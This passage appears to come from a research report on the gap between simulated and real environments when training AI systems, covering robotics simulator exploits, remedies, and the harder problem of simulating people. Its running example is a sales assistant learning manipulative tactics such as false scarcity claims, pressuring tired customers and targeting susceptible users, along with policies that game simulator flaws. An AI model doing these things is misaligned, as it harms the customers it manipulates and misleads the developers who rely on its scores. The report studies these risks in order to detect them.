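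The same analysis shows that a simulator can be inaccurate without being misleading. Dann and colleagues imagine an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still gives every policy the correct value. Similarly, it may not matter if a simulated customer makes too few spelling mistakes. A general score for how human a simulated user sounds is therefore weak evidence about how safe it is to train against.

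### What more searching cannot find

A simulator can overstate or understate a strategy's effect. The lemma limits the size of the error in either direction, but optimisation favours strategies whose scores are too high, so it exposes simulated weaknesses that real people don't have. When a strategy's score is too low, training drops it because it looks unrewarding, and the error goes unnoticed.

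Late-night pressure can be one of the 1,000 strategies in the worked example. It would raise real sales by 15 points, but because the simulator omits the vulnerability, the strategy looks like any other in simulation and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected. If the developer searches 10,000 strategies instead, that chance falls to 1 in 10,000. Meanwhile, the chance of finding the 80-point bug, a weakness that real users don't have, rises from 1% with ten strategies to nearly 100% with 10,000.

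Testing each winning policy on people and then repairing the simulator can remove weaknesses that only the simulated users have, but it doesn't add the human weaknesses that the simulator lacks. For example, a search can find how a system would exploit tiredness only if the simulated customers can get tired.

### Penalties for uncertainty

One group of remedies, which researchers call pessimism, penalises a policy for going where the simulator is unreliable. Dann and colleagues cite MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020 that learn from a fixed set of records and penalise a policy for straying from them. A policy that scores highly far from the recorded data is therefore no longer automatically preferred.

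The shrinkage factor shows why penalising unfamiliar strategies makes sense. Suppose the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point for familiar strategies and 3 for unfamiliar ones. The factor is then 1/2 for the first group and 1/10 for the second. A familiar strategy that scores 3 points in the simulator is worth 1.5 on average, and an unfamiliar one that scores 10 is worth 1.0. Choosing by raw score would pick the unfamiliar strategy, a mistake that a suitable penalty would prevent.

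For a company that wants a reliable product, the main drawback of pessimism is that it may rule out an unfamiliar strategy that really is better. The drawback is more serious for a manipulation test, which needs to examine unfamiliar behaviour. If no salesperson in the logs ever lied about stock, a strong penalty will suppress "only two left", which works on people, along with the repeated phrase, which doesn't. This removes a false alarm, but it also hides a real form of manipulation and makes the test falsely reassuring. Pessimism therefore seems useful for training an assistant for release, but not for finding out what an assistant trained without it would do.

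### Ensembles of simulators

A penalty requires an estimate of where the simulator is unreliable. A common way to get one is to fit several simulators to the same problem, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful but can differ widely where data are scarce. The developer can penalise disagreement or train a policy to do well on all the simulators. Robotics developers also rely on variety when they randomly vary a simulator's physical settings.

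An ensemble helps more when its members make different mistakes. In the worked example, averaging nine simulators with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error from 3 points to 1. The best of 1,000 strategies then scores 4.6 points on the ensemble and has a true value of 2.3, more than double that of the strategy chosen with one simulator. If eight ninths of the error variance is common to all nine simulators, however, the winner scores 9.8 points and has a true value of 1.1. That is hardly better than using one simulator, and it takes nine times the computing.

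Simulated people probably resemble the second case more than the first. Simulators fitted to the same logs will all miss whatever the logs lack. Role-playing simulators that run on the same language model are likely to share its excessive cooperativeness, however many personalities a developer writes for them, and a policy trained on only one such model can come to depend on that model's patterns of response. If all the simulators in an ensemble omit a vulnerability, their predictions will agree, so the ensemble will appear confident even though it is wrong.

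### Retraining the simulator where the policy goes

Dann and colleagues propose improving the simulator instead of restraining the policy. They describe the task as a game in which one player chooses a policy to maximise the gap between J(π, h) and J(π, ĥ), and the other adjusts the simulator to minimise that maximum gap. They call this policy-aware simulator learning, because the simulator has to be accurate where policies might exploit it.

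The method runs in a loop. A policy collects data in the real environment. A separate network, the critic, learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, and its output estimates how wrong the simulator is in each situation. The simulator learns from the new data, and the data-collecting policy earns a reward for reaching situations where the estimated error is high.

In one set of experiments, Dann and colleagues started from data that under-represented difficult moments, such as a leg hitting the ground. Across five simulated control tasks, their method reduced prediction error at those moments by a factor of between 1.55 and 2.20, compared with ordinary fitting to the original data. Average error also fell in four tasks, but in the pendulum task it rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while error at difficult moments fell from 0.178 to 0.081. A developer who chose between the two pendulum simulators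 by average error would therefore have picked the one that was less accurate at difficult moments.

A further experiment tested how well a policy performs after it leaves the simulator, which matters more. Each method had a million steps in the target environment to build a simulator, and a new policy then trained in that simulator alone. The new policies came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks with policy-aware learning, but failed in three with a comparison method that collected data by pursuing the task's ordinary reward. This is good evidence that the choice of data makes a large difference, but the "real" environments were also physics simulations, and no people or physical robots took part.

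Unlike a penalty, this method could in principle find omitted vulnerabilities, because the data collector earns reward for simulator errors in either direction. Dann and colleagues argue that the critic's mistakes correct themselves, but their argument covers only overestimates of the error, which send the data collector to where real data will refute them. If the critic instead underestimates the error in late-night conversations, the data collector will reach them only through chance exploration or the pursuit of ordinary reward.

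The method also needs more computation, because a policy has to learn to find errors while the simulator is still changing. Dann and colleagues think this is worthwhile where real data are scarce, and say that a few training steps per round are enough. They acknowledge a more basic requirement, which is that the developer must be able to choose what to try in the real environment. Doing this with a pendulum takes time, but doing it with people requires a system that seeks out messages they react to in unexpected ways and then sends more of them. In a test of manipulation, that is close to the experiment that simulated users were supposed to replace.

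Dann and colleagues suggest a gentler version for systems that learn from human ratings. Developers train a policy against the current model of what people want, show its outputs to human raters, add the raters' corrections to the data and repeat. Raters who read a sales conversation at a desk are at much less risk than a tired customer at midnight. For the same reason, they may mark the sales pressure as crude without revealing that it would have worked on them in the customer's place.

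## What robotics learned from policies that exploit simulators

Roboticists have trained controllers in simulation since at least the early 1990s. They can also run the same controller on a real robot, where a bad policy wastes some time and might break a motor. This has let them measure how well simulated success carries over to the real world and test remedies when it doesn't.

### Evolved creatures that broke their physics

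Some of the clearest examples come from digital evolution, in which a program makes randomly altered copies of candidate designs and keeps those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results. In one, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and wanted some of them to swim. His simulator calculated motion by Euler's method, which advances in small time steps and treats speeds as constant within each step. The errors are small when a body moves slowly but can accumulate when it moves fast. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

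Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution shrank the bodies to a few cells. During one long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them upwards. The repeated pushes added energy that the robots had not produced, which let them vibrate across the floor. Both simulators handled ordinary movement well enough, but selection drove the designs into conditions that the simulators handled badly.

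Robert Feldt wanted software that would brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier, and he expected an evolutionary search to take many generations to find it. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle stop. Feldt found the bug because the success looked suspicious. Repairing one bug may not be enough. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the winning design put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched their model, but ended the collaboration after the next winning design broke a different physical law.

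Some strange strategies exploit a flaw in the score rather than an error in the simulator. Sims also rewarded creatures for their average speed over land, and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A real tower would fall over too, so the fault was in the score. Similarly, if a sales assistant lies about stock because its reward counts only sales, the lie would also work on people. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories show that such exploits happen in many kinds of simulator, but not how often.

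### Virtual robots that slid along walls

Habitat is a simulator of building interiors that researchers used for a navigation competition in 2019. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether the policies that do best in Habitat also do best on a robot. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three ways, scanned each arrangement in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine policies then steered a small wheeled robot through the real room and made the same trips in the virtual copies. Each policy tried five routes per arrangement three times, for a total of 405 real trips and 405 simulated ones. The real trips took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

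With settings close to the competition's, all but one of the policies reached the goal almost every time in simulation, but their success in the real room varied widely. One reason was how Habitat handled collisions. A virtual robot that drove into a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. During training, some policies had learned to take shortcuts by pushing into obstacles. Habitat also measured each movement as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through a wall, so some routes were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible one. Sliding was a deliberate feature, common in simulators and game engines because it makes movement smoother for human players.

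To measure how well simulation predicted reality, Kadian and colleagues took each policy's score in simulation, x, and its score in the real room, y, and computed the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across the nine policies:

correlation = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all nine policies. Each product in the numerator is positive if a policy is above average both in simulation and on the robot, or below average in both, and negative if it is above average in only one. The denominator scales the total to between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that a policy that does better in simulation can be expected to do better on the robot.

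For success rates, the correlation was only 0.18, partly because nearly all the simulated rates were close to 100% and so barely distinguished the policies. A score that also rewards short routes had a correlation of 0.603, and it ranked nine of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order. When the researchers turned sliding off, the two correlations rose to 0.844 and 0.875, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell to five.

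Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously on a real robot, but their average results are less extreme. On the route score, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.77 in the virtual room and 0.61 in the real one. The six trained without it averaged 0.63 and 0.55. Scores in Habitat therefore overstated the first group's real performance by about twice as much as the second's, yet the first group still did slightly better on the robot. The comparison is imperfect because only the second group trained with random errors added to its movements. Still, the flaw seems to have reduced the accuracy of Habitat's scores more than it hurt the policies' performance on the robot.

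*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation*, a navigation study from the following year, turned sliding off because of these results. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) examined the published code of several more recent navigation methods and found that all but one turned sliding off. The exception, FGPrompt, trained and tested with it on because Habitat still allows sliding by default. A well-known flaw can therefore still affect published results years later, even when fixing it takes one line of code.

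### Noise and minimal simulations

An older remedy is to add random noise to the simulator, so that a controller cannot depend on the simulator's exact behaviour. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise to add. They evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulations with no noise, the amount they had measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. They then scored how closely each controller's behaviour on the real robot matched its behaviour in simulation, out of ten. The measured amount gave the best match, averaging 8.0 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for approaching a lamp, while the other averages ranged from 5.4 to 6.8. The scores were subjective, and each average covers only five controllers.

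The failures are more informative than the scores. Without noise, one controller circled the room by turning exactly 90 degrees every time, which the real robot could not do. With double noise, another controller came to depend on the extra noise, which was an artifact of the simulator. When it faced the lamp, both of its light sensors received too little light to drive the wheels forward together, and it moved only because random noise changed the readings. On the real robot, it jittered from side to side and made little progress.

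Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed a way to keep controllers from relying on a simulator's flaws. The developer first decides which few interactions between robot and world the behaviour needs, and models them roughly. The developer then randomly changes everything else in the simulator from one trial to the next. A controller can learn to use noise that is always present, but it cannot score reliably by using something that keeps changing. The developer also varies the essential interactions slightly between trials, so that the controller can tolerate errors in the model.

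Jakobi tested this on a task in which a robot drives down a corridor, passes a lamp on one side, and has to turn towards that side at a T-junction. His simulator had no junction. When the virtual robot reached the end of the first corridor, the simulator moved it to the middle of a second one, facing the wall. The wall behind it was solid, but the real maze has an opening there, so Jakobi randomised the sensor readings from that stretch of wall. He also varied the corridor's width, the robot's starting angle and several other details. Evolving the controller took about four hours of computing, whereas trials on a robot would have taken 17 months. The controller then succeeded in all 60 real trials, including 20 in a corridor narrower than any it had trained in.

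This is a strong result for a program of about 300 lines. The result also depends on the developer's judgement, since Jakobi says the hardest part of making the filler unreliable is identifying it. If the developer randomises too much, no reliable controller evolves.

### Domain randomisation

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied a similar idea to computer vision. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, using only crude computer graphics. In every training image, they randomly changed the colours and patterns of all surfaces, the lights, the camera position, and the number and shape of other objects on the table. They hoped that, with enough variety in training, the network would process real images as one more variation.

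The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell considerably when training used fewer than 1,000 different surface patterns. When Tobin and colleagues used training images in which the target was the only object on the table, the average error on real tables with other objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, even though the images still varied in colour and lighting. The network was trained on correct answers rather than reward, so the experiment does not show that randomisation stops a policy from exploiting a simulator.

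Later projects trained policies this way, including OpenAI's 2018 work on a robot hand that manipulates objects. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually calibrate the simulator against the real system before randomising it, so that the range of simulated worlds covers the real one. Many also give the policy a memory so it can adapt to the world it is in. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes two refinements. One repeatedly adjusts the range of simulated worlds until the policy behaves similarly in simulation and on the robot. The other, automatic domain randomisation, makes the simulated environments gradually harder.

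### Fitting the simulator to real trials

Calibration can mean measuring the parts of a system or matching its overall results. Jakobi and colleagues did the first, fitting the constants in their equations to readings from the robot's sensors and motors. The researchers in the Habitat study did the second. They tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the one with the highest correlation between simulated and real results.

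The best combination of settings left out movement error, even though the simulator's model of that error was based on motion-capture measurements of real robots. Kadian and colleagues suggest that this model did not match conditions in their room. Adding a measured detail to a simulator can therefore make its predictions worse.

The optimizer's curse also applies to the improved correlation, because the researchers used the same nine policies to choose the settings and to calculate the correlation. A fairer test would use new policies, preferably ones trained under the new settings, since those could have learned to exploit any remaining flaws. The improvement is probably still real, because there was a good physical reason to turn sliding off and that change accounts for the whole increase from 0.18 to 0.844. The competition settings already had no movement error, so sliding was the only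 setting that changed.

### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

The transferability approach leaves the simulator unchanged and learns which of its predictions to trust. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) developed it in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, using a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. They first evolved gaits in simulation alone. The best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in ten simulated seconds but only 411 mm on the robot, a transfer ratio of 0.32 with standing still as the baseline.

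To see why, they ran 5,500 gaits in the simulator and another 5,500 on the robot. The simulator had four regions of fast gaits, while the robot seemed to have only one important region. But many gaits were fast in both, so the simulator was accurate in at least part of the range. The method tries to stay in that part:

1. The program evolves a population of 40 gaits in the simulator.
2. Every 20 generations, the researchers run one gait on the robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest, and compare its real path with its simulated path.
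3. From these few comparisons, the program learns to predict how well simulation and reality will match for an untested gait. It uses three features of the simulated run, which are the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
4. The search favours gaits that are both fast in simulation and likely to match reality. At the end, the researchers take the fastest gait whose predicted match is above a threshold they have set.

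This took only about ten tests on the robot. The resulting gaits performed similarly in simulation and on the robot. On the robot, they beat the gaits from every other method compared, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 tests. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that one gait found with this approach covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality.

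The method did not find the best real gaits, which covered about 1,500 mm. This matters little to someone who only wants a robot that walks, but it would matter a good deal in a manipulation test, because the search would avoid tactics that work far better on people than in simulation. Such tactics have low simulated scores, and their simulated results match reality poorly.

### Practices that could carry over to simulated users

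Before borrowing any of these methods, a developer needs to decide what the simulator is for. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) point out that a learning system can do things in a simulator that it can't do in the world, such as returning to an earlier moment and trying something else. They treat sim-to-real transfer, in which a policy trains in a realistic simulator and is then deployed, as a separate case where such shortcuts are acceptable. The shortcuts are also acceptable if a shop wants to know whether a finished sales assistant would manipulate customers. But if the shop wants to know whether an assistant would learn to manipulate customers from real sales, the shortcuts make manipulation look easier to discover than it is, because the assistant can't return to an earlier moment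 with a real customer.

For a chat assistant, the equivalent of testing on hardware early would be trying strategies on people during training, with low stakes and their consent, instead of waiting until training has found the best one. Ten well-chosen tests were enough for a robot gait with two adjustable numbers, but a chat assistant can vary in far more ways and would need many more tests.

The developer should also measure agreement across many strategies, including some that score badly in simulation. In the online shop, the four tactics produced these sales rates:

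| Tactic | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrase | 90% | 11% |
| "Only two left" | 30% | 20% |
| Late-night pressure | 10% | 25% |
| Capital letters | 10% | 10% |

The correlation is −0.45, so ranking the tactics with this simulator is worse than ranking them at random. If the developer fixes the simulator so that the repeated phrase sells to only 10% of simulated customers, the correlation rises to 0.32. It stays low mainly because the simulated customers still do not get tired, a flaw that is visible only because the tactics tested include late-night pressure. Correlation also does not measure the size of effects. If three tactics raise simulated sales by 80, 60 and 40 points and real sales by 8, 6 and 4, the correlation is 1 but the transfer ratio is only 0.1, so the developer should report both.

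If a policy's success depends on one simulator setting, the policy may be exploiting a flaw in the simulator. Kadian and colleagues also tested their policies, without a robot, on a larger set of scanned buildings. When they turned sliding off, the average route score fell by 44% for policies trained with sliding and by 28% for those trained without it. The equivalent test for simulated users is to run the same assistant with simulated customers that use a different language model or different instructions. If a tactic stops working, it may have relied on an artifact of the original customers, or the new customers may lack a weakness that real people have.

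Randomising the simulated customers during training is less promising, partly because it is harder to say what is essential about a person than about a corridor. An assistant can also remember what a customer has said and adapt to it. If the repeated phrase works on one simulated customer in ten, the assistant can try it on everyone and continue only with those who respond, much as the chatbots trained on simulated ratings learned to single out susceptible users. The artifact would then survive the randomisation, and the assistant would appear to have learned to target vulnerable people.

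## Why simulating people differs from simulating physics

The remedies from robotics depend on conditions that may not hold for customers. An engineer can measure a floor's friction, the friction will be much the same tomorrow, and a robot that slips will visibly fall over. However, robots are harder to simulate than this example suggests, and people are in some ways easier.

### There is no agreed equation for a person

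A physics simulator starts from accepted laws of motion, and engineers fill in the rest by measuring. When they are unsure of a measurement, they know what to randomise, such as mass, friction or motor strength. A developer simulating a customer can vary the customer's age, job and temper, but has no accepted theory of how these affect the customer's reaction to a deadline.

Simulating people differs less from simulating physics than it seems to, because physics simulators also rely on approximations. The laws of motion give no simple formula for a rubber foot landing on carpet, so simulators approximate contact, friction and soft materials, and several of the exploits in robotics came from those approximations. Kadian and colleagues got better predictions after removing a model of movement error based on real measurements. Jakobi's robot drove through a real maze although his simulator left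 out most of the maze. People also have some regularities that a designer can rely on, such as their tendency to stay with the default on an organ-donor form.

A larger handicap is that errors are harder to recognise when simulating people. The physicists who saw every carbon atom at the same point knew at once that their model was wrong, because real atoms can't do that. Very few behaviours are impossible for a customer. Buying after hearing "a wise choice" three times is odd, but many real customers behave oddly too, so a simulated customer who does this isn't clear evidence of an error.

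### People change when a system tries to influence them

Economists had this problem with models of the whole economy. These models had roughly the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers describing how people behave. Economists estimated θ from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they changed x and left θ alone. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that θ reflects decisions people made while expecting the old policy, so a new policy will change θ too. This became known as the Lucas critique.

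One of his examples concerns inflation. Sellers who see the price of their goods rise cannot tell whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%. If everyone expects 2% inflation and it turns out to be 4%, output will be 1% above its trend. A model fitted to records from years when everyone expected 2% would predict that permanent inflation of 4% keeps output 1% above trend. But output returns to its trend once sellers expect 4%.

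The "Only two left" warning could fail in the same way. Suppose the false warning raises sales by 20 percentage points times the share of such warnings that customers believe. If they believe half, the effect is 10 points, as in the online shop. If the assistant warns everyone and customers come to believe only one warning in twenty, the effect falls to 1 point. A simulated customer fitted to the first month's logs will still show a 10-point effect.

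*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with them. Sales attempts shape what people think of the seller as well as the product. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025), a review of later research, describes this knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, but a chatbot may find a tactic that nobody has learned to recognise. People can also become less wary. Someone who has had months of good advice from an assistant may stop checking what it says.

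Machine-learning researchers study a related effect called performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain, a service that predicts you will like a video shows it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. Let D(g) be the data people produce while an old model g is running, and D(f) the data they would produce under a new model f. If Risk means average prediction error, then the new model's error after release is

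Risk(f, D(f)) = Risk(f, D(g)) + [Risk(f, D(f)) − Risk(f, D(g))]

The first term on the right is the new model's error with people as they are now. The bracket is the change in error because the model changes people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term "learning" and reducing the bracket "steering". A simulator that reproduces only the old data estimates the first term and leaves out the bracket, which matters most in a test of manipulation.

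Accurate prediction is still possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because a published forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can account for its own effect. Suppose a candidate's support will be 30% plus four tenths of whatever a published poll predicts. A prediction of 50% then produces support of 50%, so it is correct even though it influenced voters. Such a prediction always exists if support changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that accurate prediction is possible however predictions affect the data. He adds that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example,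 a recommender that narrows its users' tastes may predict them very well.

Old data may be a poor guide even when people don't notice manipulation and so seem unable to adapt to it. Lucas called it false and misleading to hope that behaviour would change slowly enough for existing models to work for a while. An openly temporary income tax, for example, immediately raises the share of after-tax income that people spend. He thought people's responses were most predictable when a government announced clear rules that everyone understood, and a manipulative assistant that hides its tactics is close to the opposite case.

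Economists responded by modelling the adaptation. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposes running existing models with expectations that respond to the policy. The equivalent for a shop would be simulated customers who remember earlier conversations and become more or less trusting as a result. Without memory, they never become wary or dependent. Memory is easy to add, but the developer then needs a rule for how trust changes, and there is no agreed equation for that either. The problem is therefore serious for an assistant that people use for months, but less so for one conversation with a new customer.

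### Ethics rules out the most useful data

A robotics team can collect data on falls by letting its robot fall, but a shop should not pressure people in debt to learn how sales pressure affects them. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the risk to live users as a reason for using simulators. But the same risk keeps developers from collecting the data that would make a simulator accurate in dangerous situations.

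Logged conversations fill part of the gap. Chen's matchmaking records contain real sales pitches and refusals, collected without running a harmful experiment. But logs cover only what existing systems did. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a simulated user on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They note that the conversations are only with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024.

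Engineers also face ethical limits, and they wouldn't melt down a reactor to calibrate a model of one. But they can test components and small-scale versions, then use known laws to predict what would happen at full scale. Persuasion researchers can likewise study mild influence with consent, as Akbulut and colleagues did, but they have no laws for extrapolating from a small payment in a study to someone's life savings.

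### A manipulated person may be satisfied

Developers can see directly whether a robot has fallen over, but a customer's rating may not show whether an assistant served them well. A customer who overpays under pressure may still give the assistant five stars, and training on ratings will reward the assistant for this. With real customers, developers can check for this problem, at some cost, by looking at refunds, complaints and unpaid bills, or by asking customers a month later whether they would buy again. Most of these measures are unavailable for simulated customers, who have no bills to pay and aren't simulated beyond the conversation.

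Simulated satisfaction is also hard to compare across chatbots, because what a chatbot says may change the kind of person the language model simulates. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this user drift. *The Illusion of Intervention* describes two hypothetical health-coaching chatbots that each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. One discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model playing the man may continue as if he were a serious athlete. The other talks more generally, so the model may play a less active man. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

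A language model simulating a person fills in whatever its instructions leave out, based on the whole conversation. A pushy sales message may therefore lead it to simulate the kind of customer who usually receives such messages. In an experiment on people, random assignment makes the groups similar on average, and the message cannot change who its recipients were beforehand.

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about something the conversation could not have changed, such as their race. They compare the answers under the two treatments using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of users giving each answer. Suppose 40% of simulated customers say they had savings before talking to a polite assistant, and 60% say so after talking to a pushy one. The distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. It should be close to zero, apart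 from sampling noise, for real people assigned at random to the two assistants. A small distance is reassuring only if the question concerns a trait related to the ones that might drift.

Drift undermines one of simulation's main attractions, the ability to try two tactics on the same person. Lin and colleagues found that specifying more of the person's traits in advance reduced the resulting bias when those traits were relevant to the experiment. Less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse, so adding random biographical details to a simulated customer may not help.

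### The assistant and the simulated user may share their errors

A robot's controller often starts with random settings, which contain no information about its simulator. A chat assistant and its simulated user, however, may come from the same language model, or from models trained on much the same text. In Suh and colleagues' main experiment, the assistants and simulated users all started from Qwen2.5 models, and one of the two models that scored their conversations during training came from the next Qwen generation.

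An assistant could find artifacts sooner if it shares origins with the simulated customer. If a phrase that triggers a bug in the simulated customer occurs in one in a thousand random messages, an assistant that tries ten messages has a 1% chance of finding it. If the assistant's training makes it use the phrase in one in twenty messages, the chance rises to 40%. Whatever makes the assistant use the phrase often may also make the simulated customer respond well to it.

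This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Suh and colleagues also trained assistants against simulated users built on newer Qwen models, but they did not compare simulated users from different developers, so we can't tell from their results how much a shared origin matters. Models also learned many of their shared habits from human writing, and some of those habits may match real human weaknesses. Using a simulated user from another company is a sensible check, but it will not catch errors that most language models share. Lin and colleagues found signs of user drift in several major model families.

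### Averages can hide the people at risk

Suppose a tactic raises the chance of buying from 10% to 60% among the most susceptible 2% of customers and has no effect on anyone else. The overall purchase rate rises by 1 percentage point. A standard experiment would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, compared with around 20 in each group if researchers could recruit only susceptible people.

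Robots have rare failures too, such as slipping on one unusual patch of floor, but a robot usually isn't rewarded for finding that patch. An assistant rewarded for each sale can get more reward by looking for susceptible customers, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to do.

Role-playing simulators may also leave the minority out. *Controllable User Simulation* used a language model to score how well users matched psychological profiles, and measured the spread of the scores by their entropy, which is zero if every user gets the same score. The entropy was 1.10 for real people and 0.64 for language models instructed to play the same profiles. The simulators followed their profiles more faithfully than the people the profiles came from. The entropy measures the spread of one score, not of susceptibility, but simulated customers who all behave like typical examples of their type are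 unlikely to include the unusual ones.

### When the simulator knows how the conversation ends

A developer may ask a simulator for a particular kind of customer, such as an angry or gullible one. Tennenholtz and colleagues examine a common way to build such a simulator. The developer collects conversations with an existing assistant, and a language model reads each one to the end and labels it, for instance as "frustrated". The simulator then learns to write customer messages that fit the label.

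A label such as "frustrated" depends on what the old assistant did, since the customer may be an ordinary person who got bad answers. When the developer requests a frustrated customer, the simulator produces one who gets angry even at a perfect assistant. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, because the simulated customer's earliest messages already depend on how the conversation will end.

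They illustrate this with an assistant that recommends one of two items. People buy the better item 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the other item 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each item equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained on those conversations in effect picks the outcome first, with a 50% chance of a purchase, and then generates customer behavior to match. A new assistant that always recommends the better item would sell to 80% of real customers but only 50% of simulated ones.

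An assistant that always recommended the worse item would also sell to 50% of simulated customers, but to only 20% of people. If we replace the two items with a pushy sales pitch and an honest one, training in the simulator would not favor the pushy pitch, however well it works on people, so the test would be falsely reassuring. Calling customers "gullible" because they bought under pressure causes the same problem, even though the word sounds like it describes a permanent trait.

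*Controllable User Simulation* also reports an experiment with four shopping assistants that recommended shoes in different styles. The table shows how often customers became frustrated. Each simulated figure comes from 500 conversations.

| Assistant | Real customers | Simulator told to end frustrated | Simulator with average patience | Simulator with low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
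| Very terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

A simulator told to end frustrated will naturally do so more often than real customers. More seriously, its results barely depend on the assistant. For the last two columns, before each conversation, the researchers set only the customer's starting mood and a rule for how patience changes. The simulator then updated the mood after each turn, using only what had already happened. With average patience, the results were within five points of the real ones for every assistant. The low-patience results look sensible, but the researchers had no group of impatient people to compare them with.

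Another remedy is to give the simulator the assistant's instructions, much as economists let expectations respond to policy. The researchers trained simulators on conversations with nine assistants and tested them with the four in the table. Real customers averaged 11.7 words per message to the terse matchmaker, while a standard simulator averaged 25.4. A simulator that updated its mood each turn and was given the assistant's instructions averaged 11.8. That simulator handled a change in the assistant's style well, but a change from helping customers to manipulating them is much larger.

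### Which robotics remedies still work

Developers can compare the results of many strategies in simulation and in reality in nearly the same way for simulated people as for simulated physics, because the comparison needs no theory of how people work. But they have to report results separately for groups that may be more susceptible. They can also still rerun a policy after changing one simulator setting, although if the simulator is a language model, they should check that the change hasn't altered the simulated customer in other ways.

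When simulating people rather than physics, developers should randomise the rules by which customers react, such as how quickly they lose patience or start to trust the assistant, and set these rules before the conversation starts. Random noise in the replies makes simulated customers more erratic, but it doesn't make any of them tired or lonely. Developers also have to repeat calibration, because measurements of how people responded to last year's assistant go out of date as people get used to it. Early trials on people need a follow-up after customers have had time to regret the purchase.

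Two practices from robotics fail when applied to people. The first is to run real trials where the simulator seems most likely to be wrong. With people, those may be the most harmful trials to run. The second is to treat a successful transfer test as conclusive. A robot that walks across the laboratory as predicted will probably do so next month, but an assistant that behaved well with strangers may behave differently with people who have come to depend on it.

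## Recommender simulators and audit bots checked against real users

Online platforms sometimes train a recommender on simulated users and then release it to real ones, which shows whether what it learned also works on people. Researchers have used automated accounts to test whether YouTube's recommendations push viewers towards extreme content, and others have since studied the same question using real viewing histories and real viewers.

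### How a simulator learns from logs

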